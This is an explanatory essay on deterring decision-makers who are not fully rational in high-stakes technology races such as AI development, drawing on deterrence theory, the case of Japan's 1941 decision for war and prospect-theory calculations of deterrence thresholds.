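# Deterring decision-makers who are not fully rational in high-stakes technology races

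## What deterrence assumes about the person being deterred

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect that the act would fail or do them more harm than good. Ideally, the party making the threat, called the deterrer, never has to carry it out. The target is the state, firm or group whose conduct the deterrer wants to influence.

A technology race is a contest in which being first is worth much more than being second and taking care slows a competitor down. The Soviet-American nuclear build-up was somewhat like this, and so is the present competition to build more capable AI. Outsiders who want to prevent a dangerous step in such a race may have few tools besides threats and inducements, and the people they are trying to influence are likely to be hurried and confident of their own chances. Standard deterrence theory was developed for a calmer decision-maker, who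 knows the odds, weighs them consistently and acts as a single agent.

### The terms

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone do something rather than refrain from it. Threatening a laboratory to make it dismantle its equipment is compellence, while threatening it to keep it from beginning an experiment is deterrence. Deterrence leaves the first move to the other side, whereas compellence requires the person making the threat to act first. A driver who parks across a road to deter others from passing can then sit and wait, but one who wants a parked car to move has to drive at it so fast that only the other person can avert the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, and it raises the question of how much is enough, since "go back" leaves open how far, while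 "stop" is a clear instruction.

A deterrer can make two basic kinds of threat. Punishment threatens harm after the act, even if the act succeeds, through means such as a fine, a prison sentence or a retaliatory strike. Denial makes the act likely to fail, as a lock or a missile defence does. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, treats the choice as a division of military resources between denial, which raises the chance of stopping an aggressor, and punishment, which raises the aggressor's losses. Prison can serve either purpose, since it confines some criminals and frightens other people out of crime. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that prison succeeds as a deterrent when few people need to be put behind bars, whereas its success at confinement is measured by how many are there.

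Credibility is the target's belief that the deterrer will do what it has threatened. It is hard to establish because carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, argued that every threat starts out somewhat implausible because of this harm, which may even make carrying out the threat irrational. In Schelling's example, nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Frenchmen did doubt that they would defend France.

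A red line is an act that the deterrer has said will trigger a response. President Obama drew one at the use of chemical weapons in Syria. After the Syrian government apparently crossed it in 2013, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2013), in *Rationality, Culture and Deterrence*, asked two questions that arise whenever a red line fails: could this target be deterred at all, or had the deterrer failed to make the threat credible?

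Assurance is a credible promise that a target will not be harmed or exploited for holding back. The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes he won't be shot if he stops. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a strong reason to strike first, and soon.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose that a target gains G if its act succeeds, loses L if it fails or suffers punishment, and gets S by holding back. Let p be the chance of failure or punishment. Acting is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and the target holds back when that is less than S:

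(1 − p)G − pL < S

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > (G − S) / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the chance of failure or punishment at which the target is indifferent between acting and holding back. Above it, the target prefers to hold back. With G = 40, L = 60 and S = 0, the threshold is 40/100 = 0.40. If p is 0.30, acting is worth 28 − 18 = 10, so the target acts. If p is 0.50, acting is worth 20 − 30 = −10, so it holds back. L is the net loss, so a firm that earns 40 from a forbidden product and then pays a fine of 100 has an L of 60.

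Deterrers can therefore raise p above the threshold, or lower the threshold by raising L, raising S or lowering G.

| Situation | G | L | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Punishment twice as heavy | 40 | 120 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Holding back made more attractive | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Prize halved | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Holding back made worse | 40 | 60 | −20 | 0.60 |

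Heavier punishment has diminishing returns. Adding 60 to the loss, L, lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25, but adding another 60 lowers it only to about 0.18. In this case, raising S by 20 lowers the threshold more than doubling the loss does.

Deterrers neglect S more than the other three, and Knopf counts its importance among the most profound insights of the rational approach. His example is Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, who expected to lose the 1973 war against Israel but preferred a lost war to leaving the Sinai in Israeli hands. His S was below −L, which puts the threshold above 1, so even certain defeat could not deter him. At the other extreme, a target whose S is at least as large as G has no reason to act in the first place.

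A deterrer can also push S down by accident. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), a RAND Corporation paper, treats holding back as a gamble, because the other side may strike first. Ellsberg calculated a "critical risk", the chance of being struck above which attacking looks better than waiting. He applied this to a proposal to place unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the retaliation it had to fear, but they would add a great deal to the damage it would suffer if the United States attacked first. The missiles would have raised L slightly and cut S sharply, so a smaller suspicion of American intentions would have been enough to make a Soviet attack look sensible.

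The figures in such calculations are made up. In *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, another RAND paper, Vick (1983) does the same calculation, in which a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 give a threshold of 0.50. Vick then warns that there is little evidence that leaders decide this way, and that the numbers look more precise than anyone's estimates can be. The arithmetic does show which way each change pushes a target, and roughly when one change can offset another.

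### Where the model comes from

Vick finds the reasoning behind deterrence as early as Thucydides, where an envoy from Corcyra tells the Athenians that an alliance will make their enemies hesitate. It became a body of theory only after 1945, when nuclear weapons made preventing a war more important than winning one. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of the subject to Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. Later scholars turned Schelling's largely informal arguments into game-theoretic models.

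Knopf gives three reasons why the early strategists assumed a rational target: there had been no nuclear war between armed opponents to study, Soviet decision-making was secret, and game theory was in fashion. None of these is evidence that the targets were rational. Schelling (1980) recognized this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He defended the assumption as productive for building theory and asked readers to treat the results as a benchmark that might prove a good approximation or a caricature.

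The economist Gary Becker applied the same logic to law in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The number of offences depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and other influences such as the income available from legal work. Raising legal income reduces crime even if policing doesn't change, which is the S lever again. Becker said his account didn't require people to have perfect knowledge or make lightning-fast calculations.

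### What has to be true of the target

Even so, the inequality predicts a choice only if the target knows the odds, has consistent preferences, acts as a single decision-maker and interprets the threat correctly.

Deterrence depends on how likely the target thinks punishment is, and in a race towards an untried technology, there is no track record to base that estimate on. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when the odds are highly ambiguous, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. This may help a deterrer whose punishment is uncertain, but it may equally hurt if the worst outcome the target can imagine is a rival getting the technology first.

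Preferences cause trouble at the extremes. If L grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, and the faintest chance of an unlimited catastrophe should deter anybody. Vick points out that people who would count their own death as an unlimited loss still board aeroplanes. Below some level, he concludes, they treat a small probability as if it were zero, so a deterrer cannot rely on a horrifying punishment and neglect its likelihood. (Prospect theory, a model in which people count gains and losses from a reference point and misweight probabilities, is a more exact treatment of such habits.)

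The assumption that a single mind makes the decisions is plainly false for governments and most companies. Schelling noted that some apparent irrationality merely reflects a collective decision by people who have different values and are not organised in a way that makes them act as a single entity. A threat may persuade a president but never reach the colonel or laboratory director who takes the forbidden step.

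A threat can also fail because its target does not hear or understand it, so his estimates of p and L do not change. In the early 1950s British and American diplomats tried to warn Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, of the damage his country would suffer in its dispute with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. According to Schelling, it was uncertain whether Mossadegh understood them.

Several of these failures stem from what Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, called bounded rationality. People decide with limited information, time and mental capacity, so their choices are often good enough or mistaken rather than optimal. A chess player, for example, cannot examine every line of play, so they look at a few and pick a move that seems sound. Knopf argues that governments likewise lack the time and brainpower to identify every option, gather the evidence on each and work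 out the payoffs. These limits are not a form of madness, but they mean that a target may never compare the forbidden act with restraint. Vick describes successful nuclear deterrence as a state in which nuclear war is absent from a leader's daily list of options until some shock puts it there. Scholars disagree about how well the rational model predicts behavior despite these limits.

### Four things that pass for irrationality

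Schelling objected to placing decision-makers on a single scale from rational to irrational. Rationality, he wrote, is "a collection of attributes", and Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor may each have lacked different ones. A deterrer can usefully distinguish four departures from rationality: unusual aims, different beliefs about risk, different attitudes to risk, and error. The first three change the values the target uses to compare acting with holding back, whereas error means that what the target does may not follow from that comparison.

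A ruler with unusual aims may still calculate well. Suppose a deterrer threatens a ruler's cities, thinking their loss would count for 60, but the ruler cares so little for the population that it counts for only 20. The threshold is then 40/60, or about 0.67, instead of 0.40. The remedy is to threaten something the ruler values. American planners under President Carter did this when they aimed nuclear threats at the survival of the Communist Party elite and its means of control. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Knopf cites, similarly argued that al-Qaeda used terror for political ends, so denying it those ends could deter it. Unusual aims prevent deterrence only when the deterrer cannot threaten anything the target values, or when the target welcomes the punishment, as a would-be martyr might.

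The target's beliefs can weaken deterrence more. Suppose the true chance of punishment is 0.50, but the target is confident that it can hide its work and puts the chance at 0.25. Acting then looks worth 30 − 15 = 15, so the target goes ahead, even though the threat would deter it if it knew the true chance. The deterrer can raise L above 120, which lowers the threshold for deterrence below 0.25, or show the target how much it can already see. But if the target is certain that nobody will catch it, its p is zero and no punishment of any size will work. The target may also be right, since it often knows better than the deterrer how well it has hidden its work.

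A competitor's attitude to risk, meaning its taste for gambles, changes the threshold. A competitor with 100 is considering an act that would leave it with either 140 or 40. If it values each sum at face value, the threshold is 0.40, as before. If it dislikes risk and values each sum at its square root, the threshold falls to about 0.33; if it enjoys risk and values each sum at its square, the threshold rises to about 0.53. (A modeller who measures G, L and S as utilities, as Ellsberg did, has already included this attitude, so adjusting for it again would count it twice.) Competitors who dislike or enjoy risk still respond to all four levers, though not equally. Becker showed that a given percentage rise in the probability of conviction deters risk-lovers more than the same percentage rise in the punishment, and deters the risk-averse less. He inferred that offenders on balance like risk,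 because certainty of conviction is commonly observed to matter more than severity. That inference is weakened because people who simply pay little attention to the length of a sentence would produce the same pattern.

In cases of error, the act happens even though the target's own aims and beliefs favour restraint. Someone may miscalculate, a message may arrive garbled, or a subordinate may act without permission. Threats can still reduce some of these mistakes. Ellsberg argued that the gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking measures how reliable deterrence is, because a wide gap leaves room for misjudgement and gives leaders a motive to guard against accidents and unauthorised acts. In the example with a threshold of 0.40, the gap is 1 when p is 0.41 and 20 when p is 0.60. Quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always, expresses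 the same idea as a formula.

Other errors have nothing to do with payoffs. Schelling remarked that the threat of a collision will not work against an unmanned vehicle. One advantage of denial over punishment is that it can stop an act it failed to discourage, as a concrete barrier would stop the vehicle. Error also limits how large a punishment a deterrer should threaten. If a target always understood the rules and controlled itself, the deterrer could threaten annihilation for any minor offense and never have to carry it out. But if the target makes mistakes, the deterrer will sooner or later have to carry out the threat or back down.

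Some irrationality is feigned. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate a careless attitude to injury, or a reputation for losing control, because it makes them harder to threaten. A government can do the same, so a deterrer who decides from a few wild speeches that threats are useless may have reached the conclusion the speaker wanted.

### States, firms and small groups

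The targets that matter in a technology race are states, firms and small groups, and the assumptions fail differently for each. A state can retaliate, and its programme is usually run by ministries, laboratories and armed services with different aims, so the deterrer has to work out whose estimate of p counts. A firm has assets and a legal address, and much of what it could lose can be measured in money, but its managers may fear a competitor more than a regulator. A small group may have few assets, unusual aims and no known location, and its members are hard to punish if the deterrer cannot identify them.

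Targets of the same kind can also be heterogeneous, differing in their aims, estimates of risk, attitudes to risk or errors. Heterogeneous targets facing the same threat have different thresholds for how likely punishment must be before they hold back. If three competitors have thresholds of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.67, and all put the chance of punishment at 0.50, the first two hold back and the third carries on with less competition.

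## Finding out how a particular target decides

A deterrer who knew each competitor's threshold could fit the threat to it. But the deterrer has to infer the threshold from the competitor's history, statements and conduct, which is slow and easy to get wrong. This work may be unnecessary if most governments behave as the standard model predicts, however their leaders reason. The deterrer could then concentrate on making the threat severe and credible.

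### The dispute over the rational model

Political scientists argued about this in a 1989 symposium in *World Politics*. *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (Achen and Snidal 1989) defended the rational model as a prediction of behaviour. Achen and Snidal disagreed with each other about whether leaders often make anything like an expected-utility calculation, but thought this didn't matter as long as leaders' choices follow the pattern such a calculation would produce. Several earlier books had used detailed histories of crises to argue that the theory fails. Achen and Snidal valued those histories as a source of ideas but rejected them as tests of the theory, because studying only crises leaves out governments that considered an attack and quietly dropped the idea, and because leaders' own accounts of why they acted are often unreliable.

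Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, replied that deterrence theorists assume a would-be attacker reasons from means to ends, gambles in pursuit of gain, faces no domestic constraints, and knows whether he is the challenger or the defender. They argued that the historical evidence contradicts these assumptions. Attackers who gamble for gain are fairly uncommon, and Lebow and Stein cited Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, Japan's decision to attack in 1941 and Sadat's in 1973 as counterexamples. Other leaders miscalculated. In May 1967 Egypt's minister of war estimated that his forces could handle the American Sixth Fleet if it intervened on Israel's behalf. Lebow and Stein asked whether the theory's proponents would call this a pathology outside its scope or a miscalculation that counts against it. Unless proponents decide in advance how to classify such cases,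 they can make almost any decision look rational by finding a suitable motive afterwards.

Achen and Snidal made a good case that a collection of cases of misperception does not refute a claim about how governments generally behave, though they added that a theory is not supported just because nobody has rebutted it. Lebow and Stein also made a good case that the model predicts little about a particular leader until someone specifies what that leader wants, fears and believes, which is exactly the information a deterrer needs. Knopf points out that an economist may be content to predict average behaviour across thousands of buyers and sellers, whereas a defence planner has to anticipate what one government will do on one occasion.

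### Which crises count

Threats fail often enough that a deterrer needs to find out how its particular target decides. In *What Makes Deterrence Work* (1984), Huth and Russett examined 54 cases in which one state tried to protect another from attack. Deterrence succeeded more often when the protector had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the protector. Formal alliances, nuclear weapons and firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference. In a revised set of 58 crises, Huth and Russett counted 34 successes, or almost 60 per cent.

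In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) re-examined the cases and accepted only 10 as genuine attempts at deterrence, of which at most two succeeded. They reclassified some of the others as compellence, such as Austria-Hungary's successful demand in 1913 that Serbia leave northern Albania.

Both pairs of researchers used much the same definition of deterrence, but they wanted different evidence of intent. Huth and Russett relied on the threats governments made and the troops they moved. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and looked to documents and historians for proof that the attacker meant to attack and the defender meant to resist. In the Turkish case of 1946, Huth and Russett treated Soviet troop movements described in British intelligence reports as a possible threat of force, while Lebow and Stein cited historians who saw only diplomatic pressure.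 Scholars disagreed even more about the 1958 crisis over the Chinese island of Quemoy. Achen and Snidal noted that Russett had called it a deterrence success, two other scholars had called it a failure, and Lebow had left it out as not acute enough.

Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, objected that documents are not available for a number of crises, and that keeping only attackers with serious intentions biases the sample. They reported that their statistical models had predicted 78 per cent of outcomes correctly in the 1984 study and 84 per cent in the later one. The 84 per cent is respectable but less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "success" for all 58 crises would have been right 59 per cent of the time.

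Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explained the gap between the two counts by separating general deterrence, which keeps a state from starting a crisis, from immediate deterrence, which is meant to stop an attack once a crisis has begun. States decide whether to start a crisis based partly on how likely they think the defender is to fight. Those that challenge a defender they expect to fight are therefore unusually determined, and a further threat is less likely to stop them.

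Suppose 100 states are considering attacking a country with a firm protector, which they believe has a 0.6 chance of fighting. Another 100 are considering attacking a country with a doubtful protector, which they believe has a 0.2 chance. In each group, the states' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a state starts a crisis if its threshold is above its estimate of the protector's chance of fighting. The firm protector therefore faces 40 crises and the doubtful one 80. Both then issue threats, which raise the estimates to 0.7 and 0.5. This makes 10 of the firm protector's 40 challengers back down, and 30 of the doubtful protector's 80. A researcher who looked only at the crises would find that the more credible threat worked 25 per cent of the time and the less credible one about 38 per cent, even though the firm protector faced fewer attacks, 30 rather than 50.

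Lebow and Stein included only crises with credible threats, which are the crises in which Fearon would expect the most failures. Their low success rate therefore doesn't show whether the attackers were biased or clear-headed. Signorino and Tarar (2006) used a later statistical model of deterrence and found that many of the factors involved do not have a consistent effect. Increasing one can raise the chance of success up to a point and then lower it. A deterrer cannot take a success rate from this literature and apply it to the next target.

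### Six questions about a target

The diagnosis can begin with six questions:

1. Who decides? The analyst needs the names of the people whose agreement the act requires, and of those whose estimates they trust.
2. What do they treat as normal? Knopf warns that this reference point is often the status quo, but may also be a lost past, an ambition or what somebody else has.
3. What do they believe about the odds? Their beliefs about what will happen if they wait matter as much as their beliefs about the act.
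4. How have they taken risks before, and against what kind of opponent?
5. Who can overrule them, or stop them by refusing to cooperate?
6. What evidence would change the diagnosis? The analyst should write this down before the threat goes out, because almost any response can be made to fit a favourite theory afterwards.

### Japan under the oil embargo

In July 1941, four years into its war in China and allied with Nazi Germany, Japan moved troops into southern French Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan lost 80 per cent of its oil supply and between half and three quarters of its foreign trade. The United States would restore trade if Japan withdrew from Indochina and China.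 Instead, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December as part of a campaign to conquer South-East Asia.

Japan's leaders decided on war as a group. *Japan's Decision for War*, Morton's account in an official US Army history, describes a series of conferences at which ministers and service chiefs argued over policy before confirming it in the Emperor's presence. Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised dropping the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. Army leaders disagreed. On 6 September the two sides agreed that talks would continue, but that Japan would prepare for war if they offered no reasonable hope by early October. Each side could interpret this wording in its own way. The premier, Prince Konoye, apparently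 did not think he had agreed to a war, but the war minister, General Tojo, thought Konoye had.

The dispute also showed who could overrule whom. In October Konoye pleaded for more time and for concessions over China. The navy minister would not commit himself and Tojo refused, so Konoye resigned and Tojo replaced him. American pressure had convinced Nagano and Konoye of the danger, but not Tojo, who could bring down the cabinet. Even Admiral Yamamoto, who warned against starting a war with so little chance of success, got the naval staff to adopt his plan for Pearl Harbor by threatening to resign.

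Japan's leaders treated their conquests as part of the status quo. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Emperor's Privy Council, said that giving in would throw away Japan's gains in Manchuria and from its earlier wars against China and Russia. The Americans thought they were offering to resume trade if Japan stopped its aggression, but Japan's leaders saw accepting that offer as losing their empire.

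Japan's leaders expected waiting to weaken the country, and they had some evidence for this. The head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, told an imperial conference that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Tojo feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years. Many of them accepted that Japan had little chance in a long war, so they planned a short one. They would seize South-East Asia, fortify a ring of islands and make reconquest so bloody that the Americans would settle. This plan depended on Americans being soft and divided, and the leaders had much less evidence for that than for the fuel forecast.

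Japan's record of risk-taking was hard to interpret. When the army moved further into China in 1937, it neither expected nor wanted a full-scale war. Japan was also surprised by the sharp American response to its occupation of southern Indochina. But in July 1941 the government rejected the foreign minister's proposal to attack the Soviet Union, whose tanks and artillery had crushed a Japanese force two years earlier. An analyst might have concluded that Japan gambled only against weak opponents.

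Many American officials had their own view of how Japan would decide. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, thought that "no rational Japanese could believe" an attack on the United States would end in anything but disaster. If that was right, dwindling oil stocks should have made Japan more willing to leave China. Instead, Japan proposed in November to keep troops in parts of China for what its diplomats informally described as about twenty-five years. The Americans were also reading Japanese diplomatic cables, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull learned from them that Japan was about to make its last offer. That month the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, warned of "an all-out, do-or-die attempt" to make Japan immune to embargoes.

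The United States government was also divided. In Record's account, Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing to Japan and restrict the supply further from time to time, but Acheson and Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau refused every licence. Roosevelt found out in August and let it stand. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and part of a longer American policy. If Record is right, Japan was responding to a harsher threat than Roosevelt had intended.

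### A rational and a psychological reading

Japan's leaders can be read as rationally choosing the better of two terrible options, because the embargo had made holding back far worse. With invented values of G = 40 and L = 100, cutting the value of holding back, S, from −10 to −80 raises the threshold chance of defeat from 0.36 to 0.86. A government that put its chance of defeat at 80 per cent would then still attack. Record similarly argues that the decision looks senseless only when historians ignore the alternatives. He compares it with Churchill's decision to fight on in 1940, when Britain's hope of survival depended on the Soviet Union and the United States entering the war. Both did, but only after German and Japanese blunders that Churchill could not count on.

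A psychological explanation starts with the weakest part of the plan, the assumption that a country with ten times Japan's industry would tire of the war and negotiate. Leaders who cannot accept surrender have a strong motive to believe that war offers a way out. Knopf calls this a motivated bias, in which people see what they want to see, as distinct from a cognitive bias, in which they see what they expect. Four years of losses in China made withdrawal harder to accept, and falling oil stocks left little time to question the plan.

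The two readings imply different strategies for deterrence. If the leaders were weighing the odds, clearer proof that the United States would fight to the finish might have stopped them by raising their estimate of the chance of defeat. If they needed to believe in a short war, they would have explained the proof away. The bombers the United States sent to the Philippines and the fleet it kept at Hawaii did not deter them, but that is consistent with either reading.

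On both readings, Japan's leaders found holding back intolerable. A deal that gave Japan a limited supply of oil in return for halting further expansion might have delayed war, and Japan's final proposal in November did ask for oil and trade in exchange for leaving southern Indochina. Record doubts that any interim deal would have lasted if it left Japan dependent on American goodwill. The warnings from Nagano and Yamamoto suggest that not all of the leadership was deluded. The best-supported explanation combines the two readings. The leaders were realistic about how much waiting would hurt Japan but wishful about how the war would end.

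### Tailored deterrence

In the 2000s, the George W. Bush administration adopted "tailored deterrence", in which American planners find out what a particular opponent values most and threaten that. The Obama administration kept a version of it. Knopf traces the approach to the study of "strategic culture", a term the political scientist Jack Snyder coined in 1977 for national differences in thinking about the use of force. The practical advantage of tailoring is that it gives planners a reason to consult historians and people who know the country.

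The main weakness of tailored deterrence is that the people doing the tailoring can misread the target. They can project their own reasoning onto it, which strategists call mirror-imaging, or they can reduce it to a stereotype. American officials did both in 1941. They assumed that Japan would weigh a war as they did, and many also held the Japanese in contempt. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had expected Japan to have the "good sense" to avoid war with the United States, and after Pearl Harbor he was among those who suspected that Germany was behind the attack. The historian David Kahn, whom Record quotes, blamed "American racism and rationalism" for the failure to foresee the attack.

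Expertise on a country's culture is not enough to show how a particular leader decides. Knopf observes that analysts tend to look for one national character, although a German chancellor raised in the communist East may see the world differently from one raised in the West. People also credit their own pressure when an adversary behaves well and blame its nature when it behaves badly. A deterrer with this habit will take every success as evidence that threats work and every failure as evidence that the target is incorrigible. People were divided along similar lines before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Supporters of the war pointed to Saddam Hussein's misperceptions and the lack of anyone to correct him, while critics called him a shrewd survivor who would understand the threat of nuclear retaliation.

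A deterrer who knows about divisions inside the target can try to exploit them. The usual advice is to reward moderates when they make an overture and to stand firm without overreacting when hardliners escalate. Rejecting Konoye's request for a summit with Roosevelt helped the hardliners instead. Morton writes that the American reply confirmed the army's view that the United States would never yield. But openly helping one faction may discredit it, and an apparent split may be a ruse.

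### Rating a leader's taste for risk

*Validation of Rational Deterrence Theory* (Taquechel, 2010), a master's thesis by a US Coast Guard officer, offers a more systematic method than expert judgement. The analyst starts with the opponent's strategic culture, interests and capabilities, then identifies the key decisions before a crisis, lists the courses of action open at each, and estimates their probabilities and payoffs. The analyst uses the government's choices to rate its risk propensity on one scale and its relative emphasis on gain or loss on another. A table then relates these ratings to how well deterrence should work. Taquechel applied the method to Pearl Harbor as a failure of deterrence and the Cuban missile crisis as a success, and then to North Korea and Iran.

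Taquechel's model makes an analyst's assumptions visible, so colleagues can dispute them one by one. But it is far from being able to measure how a target decides, and Taquechel calls it "notional". Two crises are too few to test it, and knowing how they ended may influence an analyst's ratings. A single rating for Japan would also hide the difference between Konoye and Tojo.

The same act can have several explanations. Suppose the earlier target, which had a threshold of 0.40 and valued holding back at 0, acts even though the true chance of punishment is 0.50. It may think holding back is worth −20, which would raise its threshold to 0.60. It may believe the chance of punishment is only 0.30. Or it may enjoy risk enough to raise its threshold above 0.50. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the act alone isn't enough to tell which is correct. An analyst should therefore establish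 what the leaders believed and how bad they thought holding back would be before judging their appetite for risk.

### How far experiments on ordinary people apply to leaders

Much of what psychologists know about such errors comes from experiments on people who have never led a government. In a typical experiment, many participants choose a sure gain over a gamble with a higher average payoff, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Players consistently reject very unequal offers, even though rejection costs them money.

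Leaders differ from these participants in experience, and they usually decide with advisers and far more at stake. Knopf, citing a 2013 article by the political scientists Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor, reports that experienced elites seem less susceptible to these effects than the average participant. He sees this as a difference of degree and doubts that experienced decision-makers are perfectly rational.

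Studies of students and the general public can suggest which errors a deterrer should look for, and probably the direction in which those errors will bias decisions. They are a poor guide to how large the errors will be in a cabinet or boardroom, and their unadjusted figures would probably overstate the size. They are an even weaker guide to one individual. If three quarters of a sample gamble to avoid a loss, a particular leader may still be in the other quarter.

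An analyst also cannot assume that high stakes will make a leader more careful. Knopf cites research in which people took more care as the stakes rose, and other research in which severe stress made their decisions worse. His examples are Kennedy, who proceeded slowly and cautiously during the Cuban missile crisis, and Stalin, who seemingly had a nervous breakdown when Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

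## Recalculating a threat for a target who weighs losses and odds differently

Japan's leaders in 1941 saw giving up their conquests to regain American trade as a loss. The threshold formula leaves this out because it uses only the differences between the values of success, failure and holding back. Subtracting 40 from all three does not change the threshold. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people value an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a starting point.

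### The two formulas

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, the position they treat as normal. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended the theory and estimated its numbers. If x is the distance from the reference point, its value to the decision-maker is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

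The 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts a little over twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The exponent of 0.88 represents diminishing sensitivity, so each further unit of gain or loss matters slightly less than the one before. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to lives, in surveys about a nuclear strike expected to kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The larger toll is 20 times the smaller one, but with an exponent of 0.88 it would weigh only about 14 times as much.

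People also distort probabilities. The weight they give to a chance p is

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 4 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance as about 11 per cent. Larger chances count for too little, so that 50 per cent becomes 45 and 90 per cent becomes 77.

The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money in three one-hour sessions for a flat fee of $25. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student's choices and reported the medians. In a separate set of problems, the median student would accept a 50-50 gamble that could lose $100 only if it could also win at least about $202.

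Together, the formulas imply that people avoid risk when a gain is probable and seek it when a loss is probable, and that the pattern reverses when the gain or loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. But students who avoided risk over gains did not generally avoid it over losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. This is a problem for any method that rates a leader's taste for risk on a single scale.

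### One threat, two starting points

If the earlier target, with G = 40, L = 60 and S = 0, decides by average payoff, it holds back when p, the chance of failure or punishment, is above 0.40.

Suppose that today's position feels normal to this target. Success is then a gain of 40 and failure a loss of 60:

v(40) = 40^0.88 = 25.7

v(−60) = −2.25 × 60^0.88 = −2.25 × 36.7 = −82.6

Holding back is worth 0, so the target is indifferent when the weighted value of success equals the weighted pain of failure:

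w(1 − p) × 25.7 = w(p) × 82.6

The left side uses the weight for gains, and the right side uses the weight for losses. The equation has no simple rearrangement for p, but trial and error gives 0.139. At that value, the 0.861 chance of success has a weight of 0.665 and the 0.139 chance of failure has a weight of 0.207, so 0.665 × 25.7 and 0.207 × 82.6 both come to 17.1. The threshold has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.14.

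Now suppose a rival is 40 ahead and the target regards parity as normal. Nothing else about the situation has changed, but the target counts every outcome from a point 40 higher. Holding back is a loss of 40, success brings the target level at 0, and failure is a loss of 100:

v(−40) = −2.25 × 25.7 = −57.8

v(−100) = −2.25 × 57.5 = −129.5

Success has a value of 0, so it drops out of the calculation. The target is indifferent when w(p) × 129.5 = 57.8, so w(p) has to be 0.446. The weighting formula for losses gives that value when p is 0.488, so the threshold is about 0.49.

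Adding the parts of the theory one at a time shows where each change comes from.

| | Today feels normal | Parity feels normal |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With loss aversion | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| And diminishing sensitivity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| And probability weighting | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Loss aversion makes the contented target cautious, but it has no effect on the target that feels behind. All the outcomes that matter to that second target are losses, so the loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 applies to both sides of the comparison and cancels. This target gambles because a loss of 100 feels less than two and a half times as bad as a loss of 40, and because it underweights a probable punishment.

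Deterring a target that feels behind therefore takes a stronger threat. The next table gives the smallest loss, L, that would deter each target at three probabilities of punishment.

| Chance of punishment | Today feels normal | Averages only | Parity feels normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 15 | 40 | 58 |
| 0.30 | 28 | 93 | 102 |
| 0.10 | 81 | 360 | 259 |

At each of these probabilities, the target that feels behind needs more than three times the punishment that would stop the contented one. A deterrer who uses expected values would also set the punishment too low at a 50 per cent chance, at 40 instead of 58. At 10 per cent, the deterrer would set it too high, because the formula overweights small chances of loss. But the formula is least dependable for small chances, so this result is a poor reason to rely on unlikely punishments.

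The deterrer can also make holding back less painful. For the target that feels behind, doubling the loss from 60 to 120 lowers the threshold from 0.49 to 0.25, while closing half the gap with the rival lowers it to 0.18.

### Asking for something back

The same arithmetic helps explain a puzzle about compellence. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) notes that most people think compelling takes more effort than deterring, although this view contradicts expected utility theory. The expected-value condition for deterrence, which Schaub (2009) also sets out, doesn't depend on whether the target already has what is in dispute.

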